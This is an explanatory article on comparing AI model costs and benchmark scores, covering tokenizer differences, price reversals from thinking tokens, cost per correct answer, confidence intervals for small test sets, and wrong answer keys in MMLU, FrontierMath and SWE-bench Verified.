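In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) counted 7,335 tokens in Opus 4.7's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) with the new tokenizer and 5,039 with the old one. That is a 46% increase, while Anthropic's pricing documentation still gives 35% as the maximum for Opus 4.7 and later models. A 30-page PDF used only 8% more tokens. A large screenshot used three times as many because Opus 4.7 accepts images at higher resolution, and a small image used nearly the same number on both models.

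To compare two models' prices for the same text, a buyer can convert one model's tokens into the other's:

effective price = list price × (tokens on this model / tokens on the reference model)

In *Stop comparing price per million tokens*, Bianconi did this with GPT-5.4 as the reference. He sent the same material to the official token counters of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: the *Iliad*, a long technical JSON file, and definitions of 100 invented tools for an agent to call. The table gives the resulting input prices in dollars per million GPT-5.4 tokens.

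| Model | List price | *Iliad* | JSON | Tool definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.22 | 3.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 5.85 | 6.10 | 10.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.00 | 7.85 | 8.50 | 13.25 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is 20% cheaper than GPT-5.4 by list price, 15% cheaper for the *Iliad* and 46% more expensive for the tool definitions. Opus 4.7 has twice GPT-5.4's list price but costs 5.3 times as much for the tool definitions. The difference would be smaller for a whole job, because tool definitions are usually the same in every request, so an agent can cache them, and the comparison leaves out output. Bianconi's company makes software that tracks such costs, which gives him a reason to stress the problem, but anyone can repeat the counts.

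In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville used OpenRouter data to examine how the new tokenizer affected actual bills, comparing over a million requests from customers who had switched their main model from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. OpenRouter counted every four ordinary characters as one token to give the two models a common unit. Relative to that unit, prompts used 32% to 45% more tokens on Opus 4.7 than on Opus 4.6.

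Costs rose less, by between 12% and 27%, for prompts longer than 2,000 tokens by OpenRouter's count. For shorter prompts, they fell by 1.6% because the typical reply became 62% shorter. Summerville says caching absorbed much of the increase. In the longest prompts, 93% of the extra tokens came from the cache, at a 90% discount.

But a cache discount doesn't by itself shrink a percentage increase. If the cached and uncached parts of every prompt both grow by a third, and replies do too, the bill grows by a third. For the longest prompts, the bill grew by only 15%, even though typical replies were longer. The most likely explanation is that customers got a larger share of their input from the cache after switching. Perhaps their software had become better at caching, or they were working in longer sessions. OpenRouter's figures are a good measure of what the upgrade cost these customers, but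 a customer whose caching stays the same could see a bigger increase.

### Discounts, surcharges and other units

Anthropic halves the price of batch work, meaning work that can wait, and adds a surcharge for requests processed only in the United States. On its rate card, standard input for Claude Mythos 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens. Storing the same amount of text in the cache for an hour costs $20, or $22 with US-only processing. Rereading it from the cache costs 25 cents, or 12.5 cents in a batch, because the discounts combine. The highest of these prices is 176 times the lowest, for the same model and the same text.

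A fair comparison uses the same pricing terms for both vendors. OpenAI also has a batch price, so a vendor that compares its own batch price with OpenAI's standard price is advertising a saving that OpenAI's customers can also get. Some charges depend on the job. OpenAI adds a fee for each call to tools such as web search. For prompts of more than 200,000 tokens, the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $12 to $18 per million output tokens.

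Other services charge by the minute, the image or the call. A customer can compare them by working out what each would charge to complete the same job. Suppose one transcription service costs half a cent per minute of audio. Another charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and turns a minute of speech into 1,500 input tokens and 200 tokens of transcript. The second service then costs 0.3 cents for input and 0.2 cents for output, the same total as the first. It would be cheaper for a phone call with long silences, because there is less to transcribe. If an image generator charges 4 cents a picture and the customer keeps one picture in three, each usable picture costs 12 cents.

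Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, made such a conversion for legal work. They asked ten models the same 17 questions about each of 123 contracts, such as whether the recipient may copy confidential information. One of the ten, Jev, is a service built for multiple-choice questions. It costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output. Two small Qwen models ran on rented chips at $2 an hour, so Zhang and colleagues priced them by time:

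cost per contract = hourly price × seconds per contract / 3,600

They counted failed requests in both the cost and the accuracy. These are five of their ten results:

| Model | What the customer pays for | Correct | Cost per 1,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Input tokens | 77.4% | $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Input and output tokens | 82.5% | $1.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Input and output tokens | 82.4% | $11.35 |
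| Qwen 3.5 4B | Chip time | 74.2% | $53.65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Input and output tokens | 81.8% | $91.89 |

Qwen 3.5 4B, a small model anyone can download, cost 40 times as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash because it took about 97 seconds per contract and had the chip to itself the whole time. It took that long mostly because its reasoning was switched on. A commercial host would run many requests on the chip at once, and if it ran 40 without slowing down, the cost would be about the same as Gemini's. The $53.65 is a fair price for someone who rents a chip and sends it one contract at a time, but it is a poor guide to what the model would cost through an API.

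Some systems incur both chip rental and API charges. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) studies small models that can call larger ones for help. It measures how many tokens per second each small model reads and writes on a chip rented at $3.49 an hour, calculates the cost of the chip time, and adds the API charges for the calls. The result again depends on how busy the chip is, because it usually processes far more tokens per second when it handles many requests together. A published price comparison needs rules for such cases, like the audited price rules that database vendors adopted.

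### Cheaper models that cost more

Different tokenizers can change a bill by tens of percent, and sometimes double it. Models also differ in how much they write, which can change a bill tenfold.

In the main study of this, *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine task sets with 11,872 questions in all, including competition mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. For each model and task set, they compared the total cost of running all the questions with the model's list price, defined as the input price plus the output price. A reversal occurs when the model with the lower list price costs more to run. Eight models make 28 pairs, so nine task sets give 252 comparisons. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, 55 of these (21.8%) were reversals.

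The table shows six of the eight models, with totals for all nine task sets.

| Model | List price (input + output) | Thinking tokens | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | 24 million | $768 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | 34 million | $527 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | 92 million | $1,169 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | almost none | $37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | 92 million | $290 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | 209 million | $643 |

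Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more to run. On one competition problem about a lottery, both models gave the right answer, with visible solutions of similar length. GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, so Gemini's answer cost about two and a half times as much.

To check that thinking tokens caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues set their price to zero and ranked the models again. The average number of reversals per task set fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28. They also report the change as Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

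τ = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / all pairs

This rose from 0.56 to 0.87. It is the same result in another form, since (21.9 − 6.1) / 28 is 0.56.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) also found that thinking tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across its tests of models with reasoning turned on.

In a second version, from May 2026, Chen and colleagues used 12 task sets, including agent tasks, and 32% of the 336 comparisons were reversals. Gemini 3 Flash now cost 38% more to run than GPT-5.4, although its list price was 80% lower. The new version divides the cost differences among their causes using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. Chen and colleagues found that the number of turns contributed to the differences, as well as thinking tokens. One model may take ten times as many turns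 as another to do the same job, and each turn is another paid request. The tasks and at least one model had changed since the first version, so the rise from 21.8% to 32% doesn't mean price lists became less reliable in two months.

### How surprising the reversals are

In the study's most dramatic result, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge ($219 versus $8), although Haiku has the higher list price. But Chen and colleagues ran Haiku without extended thinking, while the other seven models, including Gemini 3 Flash, reasoned before answering.

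This also affects the overall count. Based on the costs in the first version, 25 of the 55 reversals involve Haiku. Excluding Haiku leaves 30 reversals in 189 comparisons, or 15.9%.

Sixteen of those 30 come from two pairs of models with similar list prices: Gemini 3 Flash ($3.50) and Kimi K2.5 ($3.60), and Gemini 3.1 Pro ($14) and GPT-5.2 ($15.75). Few buyers would expect a 3% difference in list price to determine which model is cheaper to run, but the actual costs could differ a lot. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost more than five times as much as GPT-5.2.

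The other 14 should worry buyers more. On both MMLU-Pro and a programming test, Gemini 3 Flash cost at least twice as much as Claude Opus 4.6, even though Opus's list price is more than eight times as high. So reversals between models with very different list prices do happen, but less often than "one in five" suggests.

Each model also ran at only one setting. GPT-5.2 ran at high effort and GPT-5 Mini at medium, while Chen and colleagues describe Gemini's thinking as always on. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 17,600 thinking tokens per question in their price-reversal study. In *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the same model averaged only 1,615 output tokens, thinking included, on 200 hard problems. The questions were different, but a gap this large suggests that the model did far less thinking in *OckBench*. It answered only 44.5% of those problems correctly, and the whole run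 cost about a dollar. A buyer could probably make Gemini 3 Flash cheap by turning down its reasoning, but with worse answers.

Opus 4.7 cost less to run on OckBench than Opus 4.6, even though its tokenizer uses more tokens for the same text. Opus 4.6 answered 84.5% of the problems correctly and averaged 28,582 output tokens per problem, while Opus 4.7 answered 83.0% correctly and averaged 7,481. At the same price per token, the output for all 200 problems cost $142.90 with Opus 4.6 and $37.40 with Opus 4.7. For long reasoning, the shorter output affected the cost far more than the tokenizer did.

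Du and colleagues deliberately picked problems on which models vary a lot in length, so OckBench exaggerates the differences a typical customer would see. It also ranks models by tokens:

OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(average output tokens / 10,000 + 1)

DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum effort used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 at medium effort, with almost the same accuracy, but scored 60.1 against GPT-5.4's 79.2. Its output cost $4.70, compared with $9.50 for GPT-5.4, because its tokens were much cheaper. Token counts can mislead a buyer as badly as token prices, since the bill depends on both.

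### Cost per correct answer

Chen and colleagues analysed cost separately from quality. A model that costs twice as much as another may be a bargain if it gets three times as many answers right. The simplest way to combine the two is

cost per correct answer = total cost of all attempts / number of correct answers

or c / p, where c is the average cost of an attempt and p is the share that succeed. Wrong answers add to the cost without adding to the number of correct ones.

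There is a natural way to read this number. Suppose a customer keeps asking until the answer is right, and every attempt has the same chance p of success. The customer always pays for the first attempt, pays for a second with probability 1 − p, for a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of attempts is

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1 / p

so the expected bill is c / p. This assumes that the customer can recognise a correct answer at no cost. That is realistic for code with good tests, but not for legal advice.

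In 2025, Erol and colleagues used the same idea to build cost-of-pass, a measure for comparing models and strategies by the cost of a correct answer. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, applied the idea to a single model under two sets of request terms, which Moon calls contracts.

Moon used the 30 problems of AIME 2026, the school mathematics competition. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each problem five times with the effort setting at "high" and five times with it left out. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 attempted each problem once for reference, also with no effort setting. Moon fixed the scoring rules and the analysis before looking at the results, and counted every attempt the study paid for, including those that returned no answer.

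| Model and effort setting | Correct | Average cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, left out | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, left out | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 139 of 150 | 8.0 cents | 8.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5, left out | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents |

The two Sonnet rows should be the same because, according to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 5 uses high effort when the customer omits the setting. Yet attempts that explicitly set effort to "high" cost 1 cent more on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2 cents. The typical attempt cost about 4 cents either way, so most of the gap came from a minority of expensive attempts.

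Moon doesn't claim to know why. The "high" request always went into the queue before its counterpart, so a brief change in Anthropic's service could have affected one group more than the other. With only 30 problems, chance is also a plausible explanation. The cost per correct answer still differed by 13% between two orders for nominally the same product, so a 13% gap between rival models in a test like this would be weak evidence that one is cheaper.

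The gap between Terra and Sonnet is much larger, with Terra's cost per correct answer about a third of Sonnet's. When Zhang and colleagues recorded list prices in September 2026, both models cost $2 per million input tokens, while output tokens cost $12 per million for Terra and $10 for Sonnet. If the July prices were about the same, a buyer going by the price list would have picked Sonnet, which cost more per correct answer. But the test compares what a customer gets by default, which is medium effort on Terra and high effort on Sonnet. Sonnet's cost might have been closer to Terra's at medium effort. In the contract study, both models ran at medium effort, and their costs were within 5% of each other.

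### When the measure misleads

Cost per correct answer includes the money wasted on wrong answers but not the damage they can do, especially when an agent acts on them. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer asking an assistant to buy 150 shares. If the model writes "Sell" instead of "Buy", or 1,500 instead of 150, asking again won't undo the trade.

If h is the average cost of the harm from a wrong answer, including the time it takes to find and fix it, then

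full cost per task = c + (1 − p) × h

In Moon's results, Terra's cost per correct answer is far lower than Fable's, but Terra got 2 of its 30 answers wrong. If the models' measured error rates were exact, Fable would be the cheaper choice whenever a mistake cost more than about $2.89, which pays for a few minutes of an engineer's time. That threshold is rough because thirty problems are too few to know either model's true error rate.

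The contract results illustrate this even better. Gemini 3.5 Flash costs 5.6 times as much as Jev per correct answer, but it makes about 0.9 fewer mistakes per contract for an extra tenth of a cent. A law firm that chose Jev on cost per correct answer would save about an eighth of a cent for each additional mistake. The ratio of the two prices hardly matters when both are tiny compared with the value of the work.

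*Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) uses the inverse measure, accuracy per unit of cost, and cautions that with API prices it may be meaningful only when the accuracies are similar. On OckBench, Google's small Gemma 4 31B got 41.5% of the problems right, and its output cost 30 cents in total, or about a third of a cent per correct answer. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort got 90% right at 44 cents per correct answer. Gemma is more than 100 times cheaper by this measure, but that doesn't help a customer who needs the harder half of the problems solved.

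The customer could in principle keep asking Gemma, but the 1 / p formula works only if every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest. Its cost per correct answer is 2c, but no amount of spending will get the other 50 tasks solved.

Paying for several answers to the same question may not improve accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues asked four models one question about each of 93 contracts, repeating each question 12 times and varying what else was in the request. Jev gave the same answer all 12 times on 84 of the questions, and 17 of those answers were wrong. Sonnet 5 was consistently wrong on 6. Taking the majority of three answers triples the cost, but it changed accuracy by only −1.0 to +0.4 points, which chance could explain. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests of tool calls, all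 eight models failed on 14.3% of the queries.

An average can also hide the price of the last few correct answers. GPT-5.5 got 172 of the 200 OckBench problems right at medium effort, for $28.20, and 180 at extra-high effort, for $79.60. The average cost per correct answer rose from 16 to 44 cents. But the eight extra answers cost $51.40, or $6.43 each. A buyer choosing an effort setting should look at

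cost of an extra correct answer = increase in total cost / increase in correct answers

and with a difference of only eight answers, even that is uncertain.

Buyers can use different models for different queries. Agarwal and colleagues built a router, a small program that sends each query to the cheapest model likely to answer it correctly, or to none if all are likely to fail. It got 78.3% of the answers right, against 75.6% for the best single model, and cost 59% less. In such a system, a model with a high overall cost per correct answer can still be worth including for the queries that only it can handle.

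Rare expensive attempts can also distort averages. In Moon's study, a typical Fable 5 attempt cost 10 cents, but one of the 30 attempts cost $1.99, or 31% of the total. Without that attempt, Fable's cost per correct answer would have been 15 cents instead of 22. With Sonnet 5 at high effort, the five attempts at one problem cost between less than a tenth of a cent and 39 cents. Only the 39-cent attempt was correct, and a spending cap that cut off long reasoning would have prevented it.

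The price of the same request can vary each time it is run. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 competition problems. On average, the run with the most thinking tokens used 2.6 times as many as the run with the fewest, and in the worst case it used 9.7 times as many. These differences largely average out over thousands of requests, but they matter to a customer with a fixed budget for one large job.

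How a customer describes a task also affects the bill. When Smékal cut a detailed description of a programming task down to a brief statement of what the user wanted, spending rose by 29.7%, while Kimi K3's success rate did not measurably change. A benchmark with detailed task descriptions may therefore underestimate what the same work costs a customer who writes brief ones.

A small trial on the buyer's own work can remove much of this uncertainty. Smékal tried to predict the cost of a programming task from four other tasks, for many combinations of task description and effort setting. The predictions were typically off by 161%. After one trial run of the new task, which cost 11 cents, the typical error fell to 36%. A budget still had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the average cost for 90% of the combinations.

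## Small task sets and faulty answer keys

A buyer's own trial may cover only a few dozen tasks, and many published benchmarks aren't much bigger. AIME has 30 problems, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. On sets this small, luck alone can move a score by several points.

### The standard error of a score

Buyers care about a model's score on the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond because they expect the model to do about as well on other questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite pool of similar ones. The model has some true success rate p over the whole pool, and its benchmark score is an estimate of p.

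A correct answer counts as 1, with probability p, and a wrong one counts as 0. The variance of one answer, meaning its average squared distance from p, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

If the answers are independent, the variances of n answers add up to n × p(1 − p). The score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

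standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a model that gets 90% right, that gives:

| Questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 points | ±10.7 points |
| 66 | 3.7 points | ±7.2 points |
| 198 | 2.1 points | ±4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | ±1.9 points |

Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

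The formula is unreliable for small sets and for scores near 0% or 100%. With 27 of 30 correct, the interval extends to 100.7%, which is impossible. With 30 of 30 correct, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that 30 questions are enough to show the model never makes a mistake.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the score, and it works out the standard error at that rate instead of at the score. If s is the score and z is 1.96, its limits are

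(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of 74% to 97% for 27 correct answers out of 30, and 89% to 100% for a perfect score. Moon used a slightly more cautious method and reported almost the same range for Claude Fable 5's perfect score on AIME 2026.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise Miller for recommending the simple formula. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples. They simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true success rates they knew, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did better, as did Bayesian intervals based on the starting assumption that every success rate is equally likely.

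Software computes a Wilson interval as easily as the simple one, so there is little reason to use the simple one on a small set. But coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% is a minor fault compared with publishing no interval at all, which Miller found was still common in 2024.

### Two models on the same questions

In the invented example from the start, model A answered 156 of 200 questions correctly and model B answered 160. If each model had answered its own random set of 200 questions, the standard error of the gap would be 4.1 points, by the formula used earlier to compare Claude and GPT in different harnesses. That gives the earlier interval, with A between 10 points worse and 6 points better than B.

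But A and B answered the same 200 questions. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. To take advantage of this, a tester needs to know how each model did on each question. Suppose the results were:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 142 | 14 |
| A wrong | 18 | 26 |

The models did equally well on 168 questions, so the whole gap comes from the other 32. If A alone is right on b questions and B alone is right on c, then

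standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 14 and c = 18, the standard error is 2.8 points. The interval now runs from A being 7.5 points worse to 3.5 points better, which is about 30% narrower, without any new questions.

The sign test is even simpler. If the models are equally good, each of the 32 disagreements is a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 18 happens about 60% of the time. B would need to win 23 of the 32 to bring p below 0.05, which would be a lead of seven points.

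A table of total scores isn't enough for either calculation, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb that needs only the totals. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, the rule gives 2.9 points. If two models score near 90% on GPQA-Diamond with one answer per question, a lead of less than about four points could easily be luck.

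### How many questions it takes

A tester who wants to detect a real gap has to guard against two mistakes. One is announcing a difference between equally good models, and testers usually accept a 5% chance of that. The other is missing a real difference. A test has 80% power if it detects the gap 80% of the time. If the gap is δ and each model answers its own set of questions, the number of questions per model is

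n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²

The 1.96 sets the threshold for reporting a difference. If the true gap were exactly at that threshold, the measured gap would exceed it only half the time, so the 0.84 adds the margin needed to exceed it 80% of the time. Each model needs about 1,800 questions to tell 90% from 87%, and nearly 15,000 to tell 90% from 89%.

If both models answer the same questions and disagree on a share d of them, the requirement is

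n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Detecting a three-point gap between two models takes about 860 questions if the models disagree on 10% of them, and about 520 if they disagree on 6%. Miller's example, which uses somewhat different assumptions, requires 969, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. If one model's true accuracy is 90%, another's is 87%, and they disagree on a tenth of the questions, a single run has only about a one in four chance of detecting the gap. The worse model will tie or come out ahead about 11% of the time.

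Counting wins across several benchmarks can be just as misleading. Miller invents two models called Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon wins by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, but loses by 3.1 points on the programming test HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three benchmarks, but only Galleon's win is statistically significant, because MATH has 5,000 questions, while HumanEval has 164 and MGSM's 2,500 are the same 250 problems in ten languages.

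### Repeated runs and new questions

A score can change because the model answers the same question differently on another try (run variation) or because the tester happened to pick these questions and not others (question variation). With k attempts at each of n questions,

variance of the score = (question variance + run variance / k) / n

Repeating each question reduces only the run variance. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the question variance is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6. Two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

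Repeating each question helps more when two models answer the same questions, because much of the variation between questions cancels out. Wang found that most of the remaining variation was usually between runs. On HumanEval, the gap between a typical pair of models must be about 8 points to be statistically significant with one answer per question, but only 2 to 4 points if the tester averages many answers.

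Setting the temperature to zero removes run variation without repeated runs, but Miller advises against it. On a true/false question, a model that was right 60% of the time would now always be right, and one that was right 40% of the time would always be wrong. In an example like the one above, the run variance disappears but the question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, and averaging over repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Wang saw something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 left the total about the same but made question variation the larger part.

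Some published error bars include only the variation between repeated runs. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's creators for this, because repeated runs on fewer than 100 tasks can't show how much the score would change with a different set of tasks. Run variation is enough if only those exact tasks matter, as in a driving theory test with published questions. It is also most of what a tester needs to compare an endpoint with a reference copy of the same model. The Endpoint Accuracy Index makes this comparison with 25 attempts at each of 25 long-document questions, though 25 questions are few for judging how well the model handles long documents in general.

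### Why five calls on 30 problems are not 150 problems

Suppose a model always solves 27 of 30 problems and always fails the other three. Five calls per problem produce 135 correct answers out of 150, and putting n = 150 into the simple formula gives an interval of ±4.8 points. But the last four calls on each problem only repeat the result of the first, so the interval should still be about ±11 points, the same as after 30 calls.

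If the model instead had a 90% chance on every problem, each call would be a fresh toss of the same coin, and the 150 calls really would be as good as 150 problems. Most cases are in between:

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number in each group, and r measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For five calls on each of 30 problems, the effective number is between 30 and 150.

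Repeated calls on the same problem are not independent, so Moon resampled whole problems, keeping all five calls for each. For one set of 137 correct answers out of 150, this gave an interval of 81% to 99%. The simple formula, which treats every call as independent, would have given 87% to 96%. Moon's interval is about as wide as 40 independent problems would produce.

Questions that share material also provide less information than their number suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller accounted for this in an Anthropic model's score, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which means the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

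Coding benchmarks can have few sources too. All the tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 Python projects, so a model that knows one project unusually well does better on many tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) covers planning for this before running a test. Adjusting for it afterwards is harder with small task sets. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, Miller's correction for grouped tasks still gave confidence intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups worked well at every size.

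### The luck of the leader

Ranking many models favours the lucky ones. Suppose ten models that would all get 90% right in the long run each answer the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions once. An easy set of questions raises all their scores together and doesn't affect the ranking. By Wang's rule of thumb, the luck they don't share has a standard error of about 1.5 points per model. The best of ten typically scores 1.5 standard errors above the average and the worst 1.5 below, so first and last place would be four to five points apart even though the models are equally good.

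An eleventh model that really was better, at 90% against 88% for the other ten, would come first only about 40% of the time if luck affected scores to a similar degree. Any one rival would probably score lower, but with ten rivals there are ten chances for one to score higher.

This is the same selection effect as in Chatbot Arena's tests of 27 Llama variants, but here it occurs even when every result is published, because readers who look only at the top of a ranking do the selecting themselves.

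Testing every pair of models for significance can still produce false leads. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three "significant" gaps even if all ten models were equally good. A common remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of pairs, which raises the required lead on GPQA-Diamond from about four points to seven. A better remedy, if the tester can afford it, is to test the leaders again on new questions, where the winner's score will usually fall a little.

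### Wrong answer keys

More questions and more runs reduce the effects of luck, but they don't help if the answer key is wrong. Suppose a share w of the questions has a wrong key, and a model knows the right answer to a share p of the questions with sound keys. On the others, it has a chance g of giving the wrong answer that the key asks for. Then

measured score = (1 − w) × p + w × g

A model that knew everything would have g = 0 and score 1 − w. It would lose points only for being right.

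On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a preprint on wrong answer keys in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the pair gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and that answer differed from the key.

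Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the answer key was wrong in all of them. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third answer for the other. One faulty question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

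MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had already dealt with 34 of the 69 questions, and Yue and Vance's method found 29 new errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in this set of questions, but the models' answers unanimously contradicted only 34 of those keys, so the method would have missed the other 51. The 85 earlier errors and 29 new ones make at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions. That error rate hardly matters when models score 60%, but it matters a lot when several score above 90% and buyers are comparing tenths of a point.

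Some of the errors have mundane causes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper behind MMLU-Redux, describes keys that list C where the original source listed B, and questions that lost their context when students copied them from websites. Attempts to improve a benchmark can also add errors. MMLU-Pro used an AI model to write extra wrong answers, expanding MMLU's four options to ten. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a question whose key was 198.7 metres after this expansion, although the correct answer, 209.1, was also an option.

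Agreement among models is a good reason to check a key but doesn't prove it wrong, since models make many of the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of questions about images, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% to 27% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when all eight candidate answers to a medical question agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time. Yue and Vance's 63 out of 63 is a much stronger result, but they had twelve models from three makers and looked only at questions where the models contradicted the key.

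Wrong answer keys don't necessarily change how models rank. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the keys of 612 medical questions without seeing how the twelve tested models had answered. After a second look, 125 questions remained flagged. Removing them raised every model's score by two to three points and didn't change the ranking, except to separate two tied models. This makes sense because a wrong key penalises every model that answers correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 may share some of the tested models' mistakes, however, so doctors still need to check its verdicts.

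In a small task set, each wrong answer key has a larger effect on the score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong keys among 25 multiple-choice questions from a high-school statistics exam, so a student who answered every question correctly would lose eight percentage points. Even though mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one in 20 had errors. In June 2026 it released a new version that, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

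Most benchmarks may have fewer flaws. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports that a team evaluating thousands of them thought 5% could have serious flaws. But after FrontierMath, it's hard to put much trust in a low initial estimate.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Programming benchmarks use software tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench, the model can't see these tests, which usually come with the human programmer's original fix for the problem.

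OpenAI knew early on that some of these tests were unfair. For SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, it had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

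The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs.

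The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks and comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so there was little room left to measure improvement.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. Models could pass some of these tasks by using information missing from the description. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django.

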